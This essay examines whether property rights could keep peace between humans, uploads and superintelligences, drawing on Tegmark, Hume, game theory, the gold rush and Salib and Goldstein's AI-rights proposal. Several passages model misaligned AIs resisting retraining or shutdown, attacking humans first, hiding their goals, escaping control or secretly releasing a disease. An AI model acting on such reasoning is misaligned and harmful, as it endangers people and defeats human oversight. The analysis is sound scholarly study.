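# Property rights as a basis for peaceful coexistence among humans, uploads and superintelligences

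## A world governed only by property rights

Coexistence through property is the idea that humans could live in peace beside machines far more intelligent than themselves if everyone, including the machines, respected others' property. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes one such world in some detail. He calls it the "libertarian utopia", after the political doctrine that the law should do little beyond protecting people and their property, and summarizes it as follows: "Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist peacefully thanks to property rights."

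### Property, and the minds that would hold it

Property rights are enforceable claims to use a thing, exclude others from it, take its income and transfer it. Philosophers and lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of such claims because the contents vary from owner to owner: a landlord with a mortgage has different rights and duties from one who owes nothing. *Property and Ownership* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists four elements of ordinary title to a physical object: the owner may use the thing, within general rules of conduct; everyone else has a duty to keep off it; the owner can license someone, such as a dinner guest, to do what would otherwise be a trespass; and the owner can transfer the title. Some theorists instead think of property as one substantial relation between a person and a thing, and a few complain that dividing it into separate rights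 obscures its importance for a free society. The bundle is still more useful for describing a world that mixes humans and machines, since the law there could grant a given mind some of the rights and withhold others.

Owners also rely on the state to enforce their rights. If workers occupy a steel factory to keep it running against its owner's wishes, she can call the police to remove them at public expense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that once the first owners are in place, private property needs no further decisions about who should have what. Things change hands by sale, gift and bequest, and wealth may end up spread widely or held by very few people, with nobody responsible for monitoring the overall result.

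The property owners in Tegmark's world include uploads and cyborgs. An upload is a mind that runs on a computer as a working copy of a particular human brain. The economist Robin Hanson calls this an "em", short for emulation, in *The Age of Em*. To make one, someone scans a brain and runs a model with the same connections on a fast computer. An employer who has trained one em for a job could copy it a million times. A cyborg is a human who has extended their body or brain with machine parts. People with pacemakers or hearing aids are at one end of this spectrum, and Tegmark treats uploads as the other end, where only software remains of the human.

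Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a human. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes, which ranges from days to decades.

The speed of takeoff affects how many powers remain afterwards. Tegmark, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reasons that a takeoff lasting a few days would let whoever went first take over the world before anyone could copy the technology. If takeoff lasted decades, rivals would catch up. Several companies would then sell similar machine labour, its price would fall to almost nothing, and no company would earn the windfall profits it needed to pull ahead. The libertarian utopia has many superintelligences, so it would most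 naturally follow a slow takeoff.

### The three zones

Tegmark's imagined Earth is divided into three kinds of territory. In the machine zones, which have no biological life, robots run enormous factories and computing centres designed to put every atom to its most efficient use. The zones look drab from the outside, but their computers host virtual worlds full of remarkable experiences and carry out the research behind new technologies. All the superintelligences live in these zones, where they compete and collaborate.

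The mixed zones hold computers, robots, humans and hybrids of all three. Most of the intelligent beings are software with no permanent body. They can move between computers and control robots to act in the physical world. They can also duplicate themselves or merge, so their population keeps changing. Because they share knowledge and experiences directly, they are less individualistic. They also feel more or less immortal because they keep backups. Tegmark pictures uploaded versions of the roboticist Hans Moravec, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Google's co-founder Larry Page taking turns building virtual worlds for one another, and sometimes flying together in winged robot bodies.

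Residents of the human-only zones ban all machines with general intelligence at or above the human level, as well as technologically enhanced organisms. Life there is much as it is now, but with less poverty and with cures for most of today's diseases. Only a small fraction of humans choose to live there. They have a limited understanding of what the minds in the other zones are doing, and many of them are quite happy.

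This world depends on an agreement among the superintelligences to have a system of government with no rules except the protection of private property. They own most of the machine zones, and nobody else can challenge their power. They extend the protection to all intelligent entities, including humans, who are not a party to the agreement.

The human-only zones result from this rule. Tegmark writes that early on, groups of humans banded together and forbade the sale of property in their zones to non-humans. The residents gave up part of one right in the bundle, the power to transfer, to keep their surroundings human. Such a ban has to outlast the people who adopted it, so it would need to bind every heir and buyer. Some rights in land law already "run with the land" in this way. A right of way across a field, for example, also binds whoever buys the field later. The machines would also have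 to honour the ban, even when a human was eager to sell.

### Two economies

The ratio of wealth between the superintelligences in this world and the humans in the human-only zones is much larger than that between Bill Gates and a homeless beggar. Tegmark thinks this need not hurt the humans. Their economy is largely separate from the machines', apart from an occasional invention that they can understand and reproduce, so they live about as well as they would without the machines, and better than most people do today. He compares them to the Amish, whose standard of living is at least as good as in earlier times although the society around them has gone its own way. The humans have nothing to sell that the machines need, but he thinks this does no harm because the machines need nothing in return.

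That last claim is hard to reconcile with what he writes about the mixed zones. Machines there do want human-owned land, and their demand has made it astronomically expensive compared with everything else. Most human landowners have sold a small part of their holdings to AIs in exchange for a guaranteed basic income in perpetuity for themselves, their offspring and their uploads. They no longer have to work and can enjoy an abundance of cheap goods and services that the machines produce. If machines will pay that much for land in the mixed zones, they would presumably like some in the human-only zones as well. So the separation of the two economies depends more on the ban on sales, and the machines' willingness to obey it, than on the machines' indifference.

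The basic income also requires a broad reading of the single rule. A human who sells land to an AI gives up a physical thing in return for a promise of future payments. That promise is not property under the narrow concept in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which covers only things that someone can possess or occupy. It is property only under a wider concept that includes every right that can pass to another person, such as a bank balance or a company share. A government that protected land and objects but did not make debtors pay would leave the sellers with neither land nor income. The machines' one rule therefore has to require debtors to keep their contracts for ever, even when they are immensely more powerful than their creditors.

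### One scenario among twelve

The libertarian utopia is the first of twelve "aftermath" scenarios, and Tegmark does not predict that it will happen. He chose the twelve to span the range of possibilities, without claiming that the list is complete. In others, a single benevolent AI rules everyone, humans abolish property and share a guaranteed income, machines get rid of humanity, or a surveillance state stops the research before superintelligence arrives. He argues that people who are building the technology and can still influence the outcome are mistaken to ask what will happen. He wants readers to work out which future they would prefer. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a short guide to the twelve written for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, ends with the same invitation.

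He also gives reasons why the libertarian utopia may never come about. The first concerns uploads and cyborgs, which either humans or superintelligent machines would have to work out how to make. He reports that most AI researchers expect an engineered superintelligence to arrive before anyone enhances or copies a brain. Evolution had to produce brains that could assemble, repair and reproduce themselves on little energy, and engineers are under no such constraints. He compares this to flight, where engineers built a working mechanical bird only in 2011, more than a century after the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. Once superintelligence exists, it is not obvious that anyone will make uploads. He adds that the Neanderthals might have done very well if *Homo sapiens* had given them another 100,000 years to get smarter.

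Besides adding variety to the population, uploads and cyborgs would form a group between ordinary humans and superintelligences, with human pasts and something in common with both. Without them, the weakest owners would face the strongest directly.

Tegmark also asks why the balance among the machines should stay stable for millennia, when the AIs might merge or the smartest of them might take over. Elsewhere in the book he gives one consideration on the other side. No signal travels faster than light, so a message needs about a tenth of a second for a round trip across the Earth. To a small AI that performs an operation every billionth of a second, that delay would feel as long as four months does to a human, so controlling the whole planet in detail from one centre would be very wasteful. But this is a reason to delegate decisions, which a single ruler can do. In the book's chapter on how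 an AI might take over the world, an AI named Prometheus makes sure, before it escapes its makers, that its many modules around the world will keep acting as one. Slow signals make it likely that many minds will be at work on Earth, but they don't show that those minds will be independent owners.

The most serious doubt about the libertarian utopia is whether the machines would have a motive to maintain it. If they need humans for nothing and do all human work better and more cheaply, they have no evident reason to respect human property or keep humans around. Kurzweil expects them to respect humans for having created them. Tegmark replies that machines may not feel gratitude, and that even humans, who do, show little of it to the DNA that "created" them, since they thwart its goals every time they use birth control. In his account, a hierarchy is stable when it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning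 that no party would do better by changing its conduct while the others kept to theirs. This has to hold between the top and the bottom as well as among equals. A government that gives its citizens too little in return for obedience, for example, risks overthrow. In the libertarian utopia the machines are at the top, and Tegmark leaves open what they would lose by dropping the humans from the agreement. He adds that even machines that respected property rights could acquire much of the humans' land by persuading them to sell.

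### Earlier versions

Tegmark writes that many futurists and science fiction writers had imagined this scenario before him. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) argued that shareholders would go on drawing dividends from a fully automated economy, because employers can replace workers with something more efficient but owners stay owners until they sell. He doubted that a majority without shares would tolerate this for long, and expected voters to tax the robot companies and live on the proceeds, in what he called a long, comfortable retirement for the whole original human race. In his scenario, the companies own property and make contracts, as corporations already do, but they cannot vote, and humans write the law into the software that determines the companies' goals. Anyone who wants to become much more than human must give up legal standing as a human, the subsidised income and the right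 to live on Earth, in return for a payment big enough to set up a homestead in space.

In Moravec's scenario, humans make the rules and machines hold property on human terms. Tegmark's scenario reverses these roles. Moravec also described how human control might fail. In a prediction collected by Elon University, a company goes bankrupt and leaves its research division running unsupervised in space, where it turns into "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" that threatens the pensioners on Earth.

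Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would follow if people learned to copy brains before they learned to build human-level AI by other means. He argued that cheap copying would make uploads multiply and wages fall, while total wealth rose. An economist at Econlib, who had reached the same conclusion as Hanson about a later stage of the argument, predicted that wages for humans and robots alike would drop to subsistence. Humans would still consume far more than that, because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. Property rights would thus favour humans, who would be richer than the machines around them. In Tegmark's world, the same rights protect a human share that is tiny beside the machines' wealth.

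Both ideas came from the same circle of transhumanists, people who hoped to use technology to outgrow human biology. The magazine *Extropy* published Hanson's essay in 1994, and Moravec's appeared that April in the proceedings of the first Extropy Institute conference.

### What the scenario assumes

For a world like Tegmark's to work, five things have to be true at once.

1. The machines have a motive to respect owners much weaker than themselves. In the scenario they simply agree to do so.
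2. Owners are identifiable. Every holding needs an owner whom others can pick out, and minds that copy themselves and merge at will make this hard. A perpetual income for a person and that person's uploads is one kind of debt if there is a single upload and quite another if there are a million.
3. Somebody enforces the rule. The factory owner of today calls the police. In Tegmark's world only superintelligences have the power to stop a superintelligence, so the police and the most dangerous potential thieves come from the same small class.
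4. Humans have an income. Where machines do all work better and more cheaply, wages will not provide one, which leaves whatever humans can draw from the things they own.
5. The rules cover what matters. Ordinary law forbids people to kill with the guns they own, and that prohibition is not, strictly speaking, a rule of property. A government with no other rules must either derive such prohibitions from ownership or do without them, and Tegmark concedes that his libertarian utopia would permit a good deal of preventable suffering.

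## When taking pays more than respecting ownership

Suppose a machine wants a field that a human owns and is strong enough to seize it. If the machine cares only about its own gains and losses, it does better by taking the field when V − S − L is greater than D. V is the field's value to the machine, S is what it loses in carrying out the seizure, and L is any later losses, such as penalties. D is the value of its future dealings with the owner if it leaves the owner alone.

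With V at 100, S at 5 and D at 2, a machine that faced no later losses would end up with 95 instead of 2 by taking the field, so only later losses above 93 would deter it. If those losses are uncertain, a machine that goes by expected value will multiply each one by its probability. A penalty of 1,000 with a 10% probability counts as 100, which is enough to deter it. At 9% the penalty counts as only 90, so the machine takes the field.

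V is the field's worth to the taker, so the owner's attachment to the field doesn't affect it. A machine that could get ten times as much out of the same field would have a V of 1,000, and only later losses above 993 would deter it. Greater ability tends to raise V and lower S.

The machine may also be able to buy. If the owner will sell for 10 and keep dealing with the machine afterwards, buying leaves it with 92, against 95 for taking before any later loss. Buying is then better if taking would lead to a later loss of more than 3. At a price of 60, that loss would have to exceed 53. The ban on sales in Tegmark's human-only zones removes this peaceful option. A machine that wants land there must take it or go without, so the later loss must again exceed 93 to deter taking.

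The researcher Katja Grace made a similar comparison when she considered Hanson's claim that law is humans' best protection against superintelligent robots. In her version, a creature with the power to take a human's property does so if the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything the human might produce with it. Once AI is cheap and capable enough, replacing the human with a machine would improve the use of the resources enough to cover the costs of both the theft and the replacement. It would then be efficient to kill the human, perhaps soon after machines overtook people. Grace had assumed that law would protect humans only while AI was about as weak as they were. She partly changed her mind when she noticed that this reasoning considers one powerful AI and one person, then assumes that the result also holds for many of each.

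### Hume's powerless creatures

In section 3 of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans, so inferior in body and mind that they could never resist humans or make them feel their resentment, however badly they were provoked. He argues that humans would owe these creatures "gentle usage" out of humanity but nothing as a matter of justice, and that the creatures could own nothing. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions", he writes, and they would have to give up anything humans coveted at once.

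This conclusion follows from Hume's view that rules of justice, including those of property, arise entirely from their usefulness to the people who live under them. He supports this view by describing circumstances in which the rules would stop being useful and so would no longer bind people. If nature supplied everything in unlimited quantities, nobody would bother to divide things into yours and mine. If everyone cared as much for others as for themselves, fences between fields would serve no purpose. After a shipwreck, or in a starving city under siege, people may seize what they need to survive, because observing the rules would no longer preserve anyone. The powerless creatures are another such case, because property rules are useful to the strong only when breaking them brings trouble, and these creatures cannot cause any.

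Hume in effect sets S and L in the calculation to zero. Only compassion is left to restrain the strong, and he doubts that it is reliable. He says Europeans were so superior to the Indians that they imagined themselves in this position and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". The word "imagined" suggests that he thought they were wrong about the facts. A stronger party that overestimates its superiority may still act on that belief and harm the weaker party.

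In the chapter *Constitutional Contract*, the economist James Buchanan tries to derive law and property from self-interested behaviour without Hume's requirement that the parties be roughly equal. The next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, adds that the terms people agree on will depend directly on the differences between them, real or supposed. Very unequal parties might still strike a bargain, but it could leave the weaker one with very little.

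### When the strong are rivals

Hume writes as though the stronger side acted as one. But Tegmark's superintelligences compete with one another, so a machine that seized a human's field might come into conflict with another machine that wanted the field or did not want its rival to grow. Hume's premise that taking brings no inconvenience may therefore fail even when the owner is helpless, because someone else can make the taker suffer a later loss.

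Rival machines could respect each other's property without respecting a human's, just as ranchers of equal strength respect each other's herds without the cattle owning anything. The machines could divide the humans' land among themselves and keep to the division. A human owner is safe only if the rivals treat her title as one of the boundaries they defend against each other.

Hume himself gives an example of a stronger side that did not stay united. In many nations, he says, men denied women all property, and men acting together were strong enough to maintain this tyranny everywhere. Yet women were commonly able to "break the confederacy" and share in the rights of society, because they had influence over individual men. He also describes justice as spreading from families to societies, and then between societies, as people find it useful to deal with one another. His argument therefore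 applies when the stronger side is united, but it applies to a divided side only if nobody among the strong has a reason to side with the weaker party.

Grace thinks that law can supply such a reason. Without law, if no agent is more powerful than all the rest combined, the strongest coalition takes what it wants, and the continuing conflict harms everyone. She defines law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated in any smaller conflict. An agent that breaks the commitment can expect punishment unless a majority, weighted by power, defects with it at the same time. Such a plot is hard to arrange because each agent the plotters approach risks punishment for keeping quiet, and so has good reason to expose them, and because a bigger plot is more likely to be noticed. This argument doesn't depend on human nature. Grace adds that agents may fear becoming the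 next minority to be robbed.

Compassion and conformity also help keep human law stable, and machines may have less of either. Grace tried to judge how much this matters by considering groups that many people would not mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. She thought people usually treat these groups much better than they would without law, but said she had not looked into it extensively. Her impression is weak evidence, particularly since governments have often used the law itself to take property from minorities.

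On her account, the number of powerful agents matters more than how far their power exceeds that of humans. Three machines with as much power as everyone else combined could easily organize a takeover. A great many machines would find it about as hard to agree to rob humans as people today would find it to agree to rob a minority. She warns, however, against any obvious line at which the law might stop applying, because machines could all come to expect an attack on those beyond it without having to plot. A wide range of robots and human-machine mixtures would blur the line, while separate laws for humans and machines would sharpen it. By this test, Tegmark's uploads and cyborgs make humans safer, but the separate rules in his human-only zones make the people inside easier to single out.

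The argument also depends on secret agreement being difficult. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture abstract, lists the limits that make law valuable to humans, including limited memory, bias and trouble coordinating at scale without rules. It argues that agents without those limits have less reason to value the rule of law. Tegmark's software minds can merge and share experiences directly, so a majority of them might very quickly agree to stop respecting humans' property rights. Direct sharing would also help loyal machines catch a plot early, but only if they were inclined to object, and humans would have no part in the conversation.

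### Hawks, doves and possessors

Animals often respect each other's territory without any law. Biologists explain this with the hawk–dove game, in which two players compete for something both want. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, while a dove threatens but gives way if the other attacks. Suppose the prize is worth 100 points and an injury loses a player 300 points. When two equally strong hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 100 or losing 300, for an average of −100. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 100 and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get 50 each on average.

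A hawk does better than a dove in a population of doves, but worse in a population of hawks. With these numbers, the mixture settles at one hawk in three, where both strategies have the same average payoff, about 33. A third strategy, which the biologist John Maynard Smith called "bourgeois", is to play hawk if you already possess the thing and dove if you are the newcomer. If each player is the possessor half the time, the average payoffs to the player named on the left are as follows.

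| | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| Dove | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Bourgeois | −50 | 75 | 50 |

When everyone plays bourgeois, each player gets 50. A player who switched to hawk would get 0, and one who switched to dove would get 25, so nobody gains by changing. This holds whenever the loss from an injury exceeds the value of the prize. The players never fight, and they behave as if they recognized ownership.

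A rule that the newcomer always gets the prize would avoid fights as well as a rule that the possessor keeps it. Possession wins only if it is the focal point, the rule that each party settles on because it expects the others to do the same. Kimbrough (2011), in *Invasion, Self-Defense and Third-Party Enforcement*, reports two explanations of why possession might be the focal point. Herbert Gintis argues that people hate to lose what they have, so owners will fight harder than challengers. Catherine Hafer argues that where fights over a resource recur, holding it suggests that the owner has won before. Neither explanation helps a human against a superintelligence, which can see how weak she is and doesn't need to infer her strength from the fact that she still has her land.

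Unequal strength also changes the payoffs. Suppose the newcomer would win 60% of fights. If it attacks an owner who is sure to fight back, its expected gain from the prize is 60 and its expected loss from injury is 120, so it does better to walk away. Attacking such an owner becomes worthwhile only when the newcomer's chance of winning exceeds 75%. At 98%, its expected gain is 98 and its expected loss is 6, which leaves it 92 ahead even against the most determined owner. The owner can expect to lose 292 by resisting, so she will probably give way, and the newcomer then gets the full 100. Respect for ownership can therefore survive a modest difference in strength but not a very large one. Two superintelligences might defer to each other over land that one of them had taken from a human, though neither would have had any reason in this game to defer to the human.

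### Claims in the gold fields

The economist John Umbeck studied the Californian gold rush to see how property arises among armed people with almost no government. In *The California Gold Rush* (1977), he assumes that everyone is a potential thief and will steal when they stand to gain more than they stand to lose. The more valuable a property is, the more a thief gains by stealing it, and the more its owner must spend on keeping others out.

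James Marshall found gold at John Sutter's sawmill in January 1848, nine days before the treaty that ended the Mexican-American War. In February the American governor abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining land and did not replace them. He could hardly have enforced new ones, since soldiers on $7 a month were deserting for the mines. Until 1866 the miners were legally trespassers on federal land. Sutter tried to charge them up to half of the gold they found near the mill, although the governor had refused him title. He later reduced his share to a third, then gave it up when a party from Oregon declined to pay.

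Up to 10,000 people were mining by the end of 1848, and observers reported little violence. Umbeck found no agreements from that year giving anyone exclusive rights to land. Gold-bearing land was plentiful, and a miner who felt crowded could move upstream more easily than he could fight. Tens of thousands more people arrived in 1849. Miners then began to meet and fix the boundaries of a district and the size of a claim, such as thirty feet square near Nevada City. A miner usually had to keep working his claim to hold it, and in return the others would help him drive off intruders.

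Umbeck collected nearly 200 of these contracts, and in every one the miners had settled the terms by majority vote. He reasons that if miners were about equally good at shooting each other, the larger side would win any fight, so a vote gave the same result without bloodshed. In one of his cases, the first arrivals at a river bar had taken large claims. Newcomers soon outnumbered them, called a meeting and voted to cut every claim to forty feet, and the owners could not stop them. Even then the miners chose their new claims in order of arrival, so the early owners kept some advantage.

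The general theory in *Might Makes Rights* (1981), as Kimbrough summarizes it, is that people will agree to give each person about as much as that person could have won by fighting. Equally strong miners should therefore end up with claims of equal value, so claims on richer ground should be smaller. Applied to humans and superintelligences, the theory implies that humans would get almost nothing.

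The evidence for that step is thin. Umbeck's 1977 paper assumes that the miners were about equally strong rather than measuring their strength, so it cannot show that weaker miners got smaller claims. The vote on the river bar is the only case he found in which outsiders outnumbered a whole district. He also writes that nearly every miner carried a gun, but Lavoie reports in *A Court of the People* that most left their firearms in San Francisco to lighten the journey inland.

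Shared culture could also explain why the miners' claims were equal. Zerbe and Anderson (2001), in *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions*, argue that the miners relied on ideas they already shared, such as equality, respect for property and reward in proportion to work. These ideas served as focal points and led to rules that miners were willing to defend, including majority rule and first come, first served. Where people are equally strong, dividing land by force gives much the same result as dividing it fairly, so it is hard to tell from the gold fields which explanation is right. If Zerbe and Anderson are right, the peace depended partly on a culture that machines might not share.

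The claims were also less safe than Umbeck thought. He points out that miners paid thousands of dollars for the richer claims and spent heavily on ditches and sluices, which they would hardly have done without expecting to keep them. But Clay and Wright (2004), in *Order Without Law*, found that the codes dealt as much with the rights of claim-jumpers, who moved onto other miners' claims, as with the rights of holders. Everyone was racing to find a few very rich deposits, and Kimbrough explains that a miner who wanted to be free to jump claims had to let others do the same. The result was chronic insecurity and litigation. The two findings could both be true if a claim was fairly safe while its holder was working it and exposed once he stopped. Clay and Wright (2012), in *Gold Rush Legacy*, likewise describe a system that protected active users. Such a rule would be a poor model for humans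 who wanted to leave their land as it was while living beside machines that could use all of it.

Two sides may fail to make a bargain even when it would benefit both. Clay (2005), in *Anarchy, Property Rights, and Violence*, studied the squatter wars on Californian farmland in the 1850s and 1860s. Landholders and squatters could have made enforceable contracts to limit the damage from uncertain titles, but they rarely did.

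Kimbrough used a computer simulation to test what happens to such rules over time. His agents search a grid for a resource, and each has a fixed disposition on whether to invade others' claims, defend its own, and help enforce other agents' claims. A majority of nearby agents settles each dispute, and successful dispositions spread through the population. Claims became much less secure when the resource was scarce, especially when its yield also varied a lot from place to place. Helping to enforce other agents' claims stayed rare under every condition he tried.

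His agents had no courts and no way to commit themselves in advance, so the simulation does not refute Grace's idea of law. But it does show a problem that such a law would have to overcome, which is that an agent that protects someone else's property bears the burden while the owner gets most of the benefit. A superintelligence will leave a human's field alone, or defend it against another superintelligence, only if it would otherwise lose something it values more than the field. The human cannot inflict that loss by force, but the superintelligence might lose profitable trade with humans, or risk being robbed in turn if it helps to rob them.

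## Trade with humans as a reason to respect their property

The profits a machine expects from later dealings with a human (D in the calculation above) give it a reason to respect her property even without a threat of force. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law could make these profits very large by letting AIs own property and trade with humans. Their plan therefore starts with humans respecting the property of machines.

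They have in mind AIs that are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals humans don't share, and that plan around what others are likely to do. The AIs are also moderately powerful, too strong for humans to simply switch off but not strong enough to count on defeating humans without significant losses. This range is wide, though it may not include the superintelligences in Tegmark's world.

### The game without rights

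Under current law an AI belongs to the company that made it, which may copy, change or delete it. An AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less to the company than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the company has good reason to retrain or replace it. The AI would then achieve little of what it wanted, which gives it a reason to resist. Because police and governments would side with the company, escaping would not make the AI safe for long. It would do better to disable humans permanently, and humans who foresee this have a reason to strike first. Threats of punishment would not deter the AI, since it already expects the worst humans can do to it.

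Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, AIs and humans. An attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so attacks by humans include shutting an AI down or retraining it. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
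| AIs ignore the humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back.

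The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order depends on three assumptions: a successful attacker gains control of whatever survives, fighting destroys a lot, and it is better to attack than to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### A right not to be harmed

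One response would be to forbid companies from deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent, while still letting them decide what work it does. Under this rule, the AIs could attack or obey, and humans could exploit them or leave them alone.

| | Humans exploit the AIs | Humans leave the AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs obey | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

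The AIs now prefer obeying (1,500) to attacking (1,000) when humans exploit them, and humans prefer exploiting obedient AIs (3,500) to leaving them alone (3,000). Neither side would gain by changing its conduct, so there is a kind of peace. Oddly, humans would be less safe if they stopped exploiting the AIs, because the AIs could then get 5,000 by attacking.

This peace is also fragile. The protection works by giving the AIs 1,500 of the 5,000 that humans could have seized. If a one-sided attack had been worth only 3,999, no division could have given both sides enough, because the AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone.

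The AIs would also have reason to doubt that the protection would last. Humans would lose whatever the AIs gained from it, so humans would always be tempted to withdraw it, especially if they expected the AIs to grow stronger and wanted to act while they still could. AIs that expected this would attack first. A right to trade is different because both sides benefit from keeping it.

### Trade in place of war

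Ordinary commerce can also be a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein imagine a buyer and a seller who each get 3 if the seller delivers and the buyer pays. A buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, and a seller who takes the money and keeps the goods gets the same. If neither keeps the bargain, each gets 1. Both are tempted to cheat, so they don't trade. An enforceable contract solves the problem because the victim can sue. After damages and legal costs, a cheater gets only 2, so both do better by keeping the bargain.

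Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But they could make smaller agreements. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for time on human-owned computers, which it would use for its own purposes. If either side broke that agreement, a court could still order it to pay.

For trade with humans to work, an AI needs three rights: to make contracts, to own what it earns, and to sue anyone who injures it or damages its property. Otherwise its owner could confiscate its earnings, and humans could force any terms on it by threatening to destroy it. Corporations already have all three rights. Unlike Tegmark's software minds, which copy themselves at will, the AIs in Salib and Goldstein's proposal would not be allowed to improve or copy themselves freely, since AIs that did so could quickly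 become too powerful for the bargain to hold.

A single trade is worth 3, far less than the 5,000 from an attack. But an attack can happen only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001, and the game becomes the following.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs trade | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

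Neither side now gains by attacking a partner that is willing to trade. However, a side that expects an attack still does better to attack as well, so peace depends on what each side expects of the other. Suppose trade is worth 6,000 to each side over 2,000 rounds. The AIs should then trade only if they think humans are less than 50% likely to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, they can accept a risk of up to 83%, but if it is worth 5,001, even a risk of one in a thousand is too high. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs legal rights would help by showing that humans intended to trade.

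### How long trade has to last

The model ignores discounting, the practice of giving less weight to later gains. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more rounds were needed, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each round counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of 3s is worth only 3,000. To exceed 5,000, the discount has to be below 0.06% a round. A risk that trade will end has the same effect. With one round a day, 0.06% comes to about 20% a year, so on these numbers an AI that expected a higher yearly risk would do better to attack now.

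A known end date for trade is worse still. Both sides expect an attack on that day, so each wants to attack the day before, and so on back to the present. Salib accepted this when Daniel Filan interviewed him in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). The argument works only if both sides believe that profitable trade could continue indefinitely, or at least that its end is too distant and uncertain to plan around. When Filan joked that perhaps nobody should look into how long humans will have something to sell, Salib agreed that this was one option, in the hope that the AIs didn't find out either, but he thought it would be better on average to know. He hopes that trade in the short and medium term would bring AIs under the law, which could then shape what happened later.

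The model also keeps the reward for attacking at 5,000 however long the two sides have traded. In practice, trade would make both sides richer, so the reward for attacking would increase.

Treating all humans as one player also hides what happens to individual owners. A machine that seized one woman's field would lose only its trade with her, unless other people refused to trade with it or the law punished it. Trade alone therefore gives the most protection to people with the most to sell and none to those with nothing to sell, such as young children.

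The destruction caused by war gives both sides a reason to settle peacefully, but it doesn't give the stronger side a reason to respect what the weaker side already owns. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more. But suppose the AIs' chance of winning rose to 95%. They could then expect 76% from a war, and humans only 4%. A peaceful settlement could still be better for both, but the AIs could demand more than three-quarters of everything in return for peace. As in Umbeck's theory of the gold fields, the weaker side keeps roughly what it could have won by fighting, whatever it owned before.

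Some evidence suggests that trade makes violence less likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial in Israel, people who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. All of this evidence concerns humans, who could not manufacture cheaper replacements for their trading partners.

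### AIs too weak to win

The case for rights is stronger for AIs that would probably lose a war. For example, an AI of roughly human ability might want only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it has no rights, humans will see any paperclips it makes for itself as a sign of a fault, so it has to hide what it wants, escape, or persuade someone to free it. If it can earn money and buy wire, it can pursue its goal openly, and theft or fraud would put its business at risk. Humans benefit from its work and learn what it is trying to do. This argument assumes that the AI keeps what it earns.

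Property rights change what an AI may legally do, but they don't remove its reasons for breaking the law. An AI with a paperclip factory might make more paperclips if it secretly released a disease that killed its human competitors, since it could not fall ill itself. Most people never seriously consider such crimes, but an AI without human scruples would, and it would obey the law only as long as it expected to be caught breaking it. Fines and confiscation do at least become a real threat once the AI has something to lose.

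### Designs and repairs

Trade can protect humans only if they have something to sell. Economists' standard argument is that humans could still be hired even if AIs became better than them at every job, because trade depends on comparative advantage. Having a comparative advantage in a good means being able to make it while giving up less of other goods than a trading partner would.

Suppose an AI can make 100 designs or carry out 50 repairs in an hour, while a human can make 1 design or carry out 5 repairs. The AI is faster at both, but it gives up 2 designs for every repair it does, while the human gives up only 0.2. Both therefore gain if the human does repairs for the AI in exchange for between 0.2 and 2 designs each. If they trade one design per repair, the human receives 5 designs for an hour of repairs, when she could have made only 1 herself. The AI gives her 5 designs, but would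 have given up 10 to do the repairs itself.

This calculation assumes that the human is there, but she needs food, energy and somewhere to live. Suppose the resources that sustain her could run a second AI instead. In the hour she takes to do 5 repairs, that AI could do 50 repairs or produce 100 designs. At a price of 1 design per repair, trading with her saves the first AI only 5 designs an hour. The saving can never exceed 9, because she won't accept less than 0.2 of a design per repair. If losing this trade were the only drawback of taking her resources, trade at a price of 1 would protect her only if those resources could run less than a twentieth of an AI.

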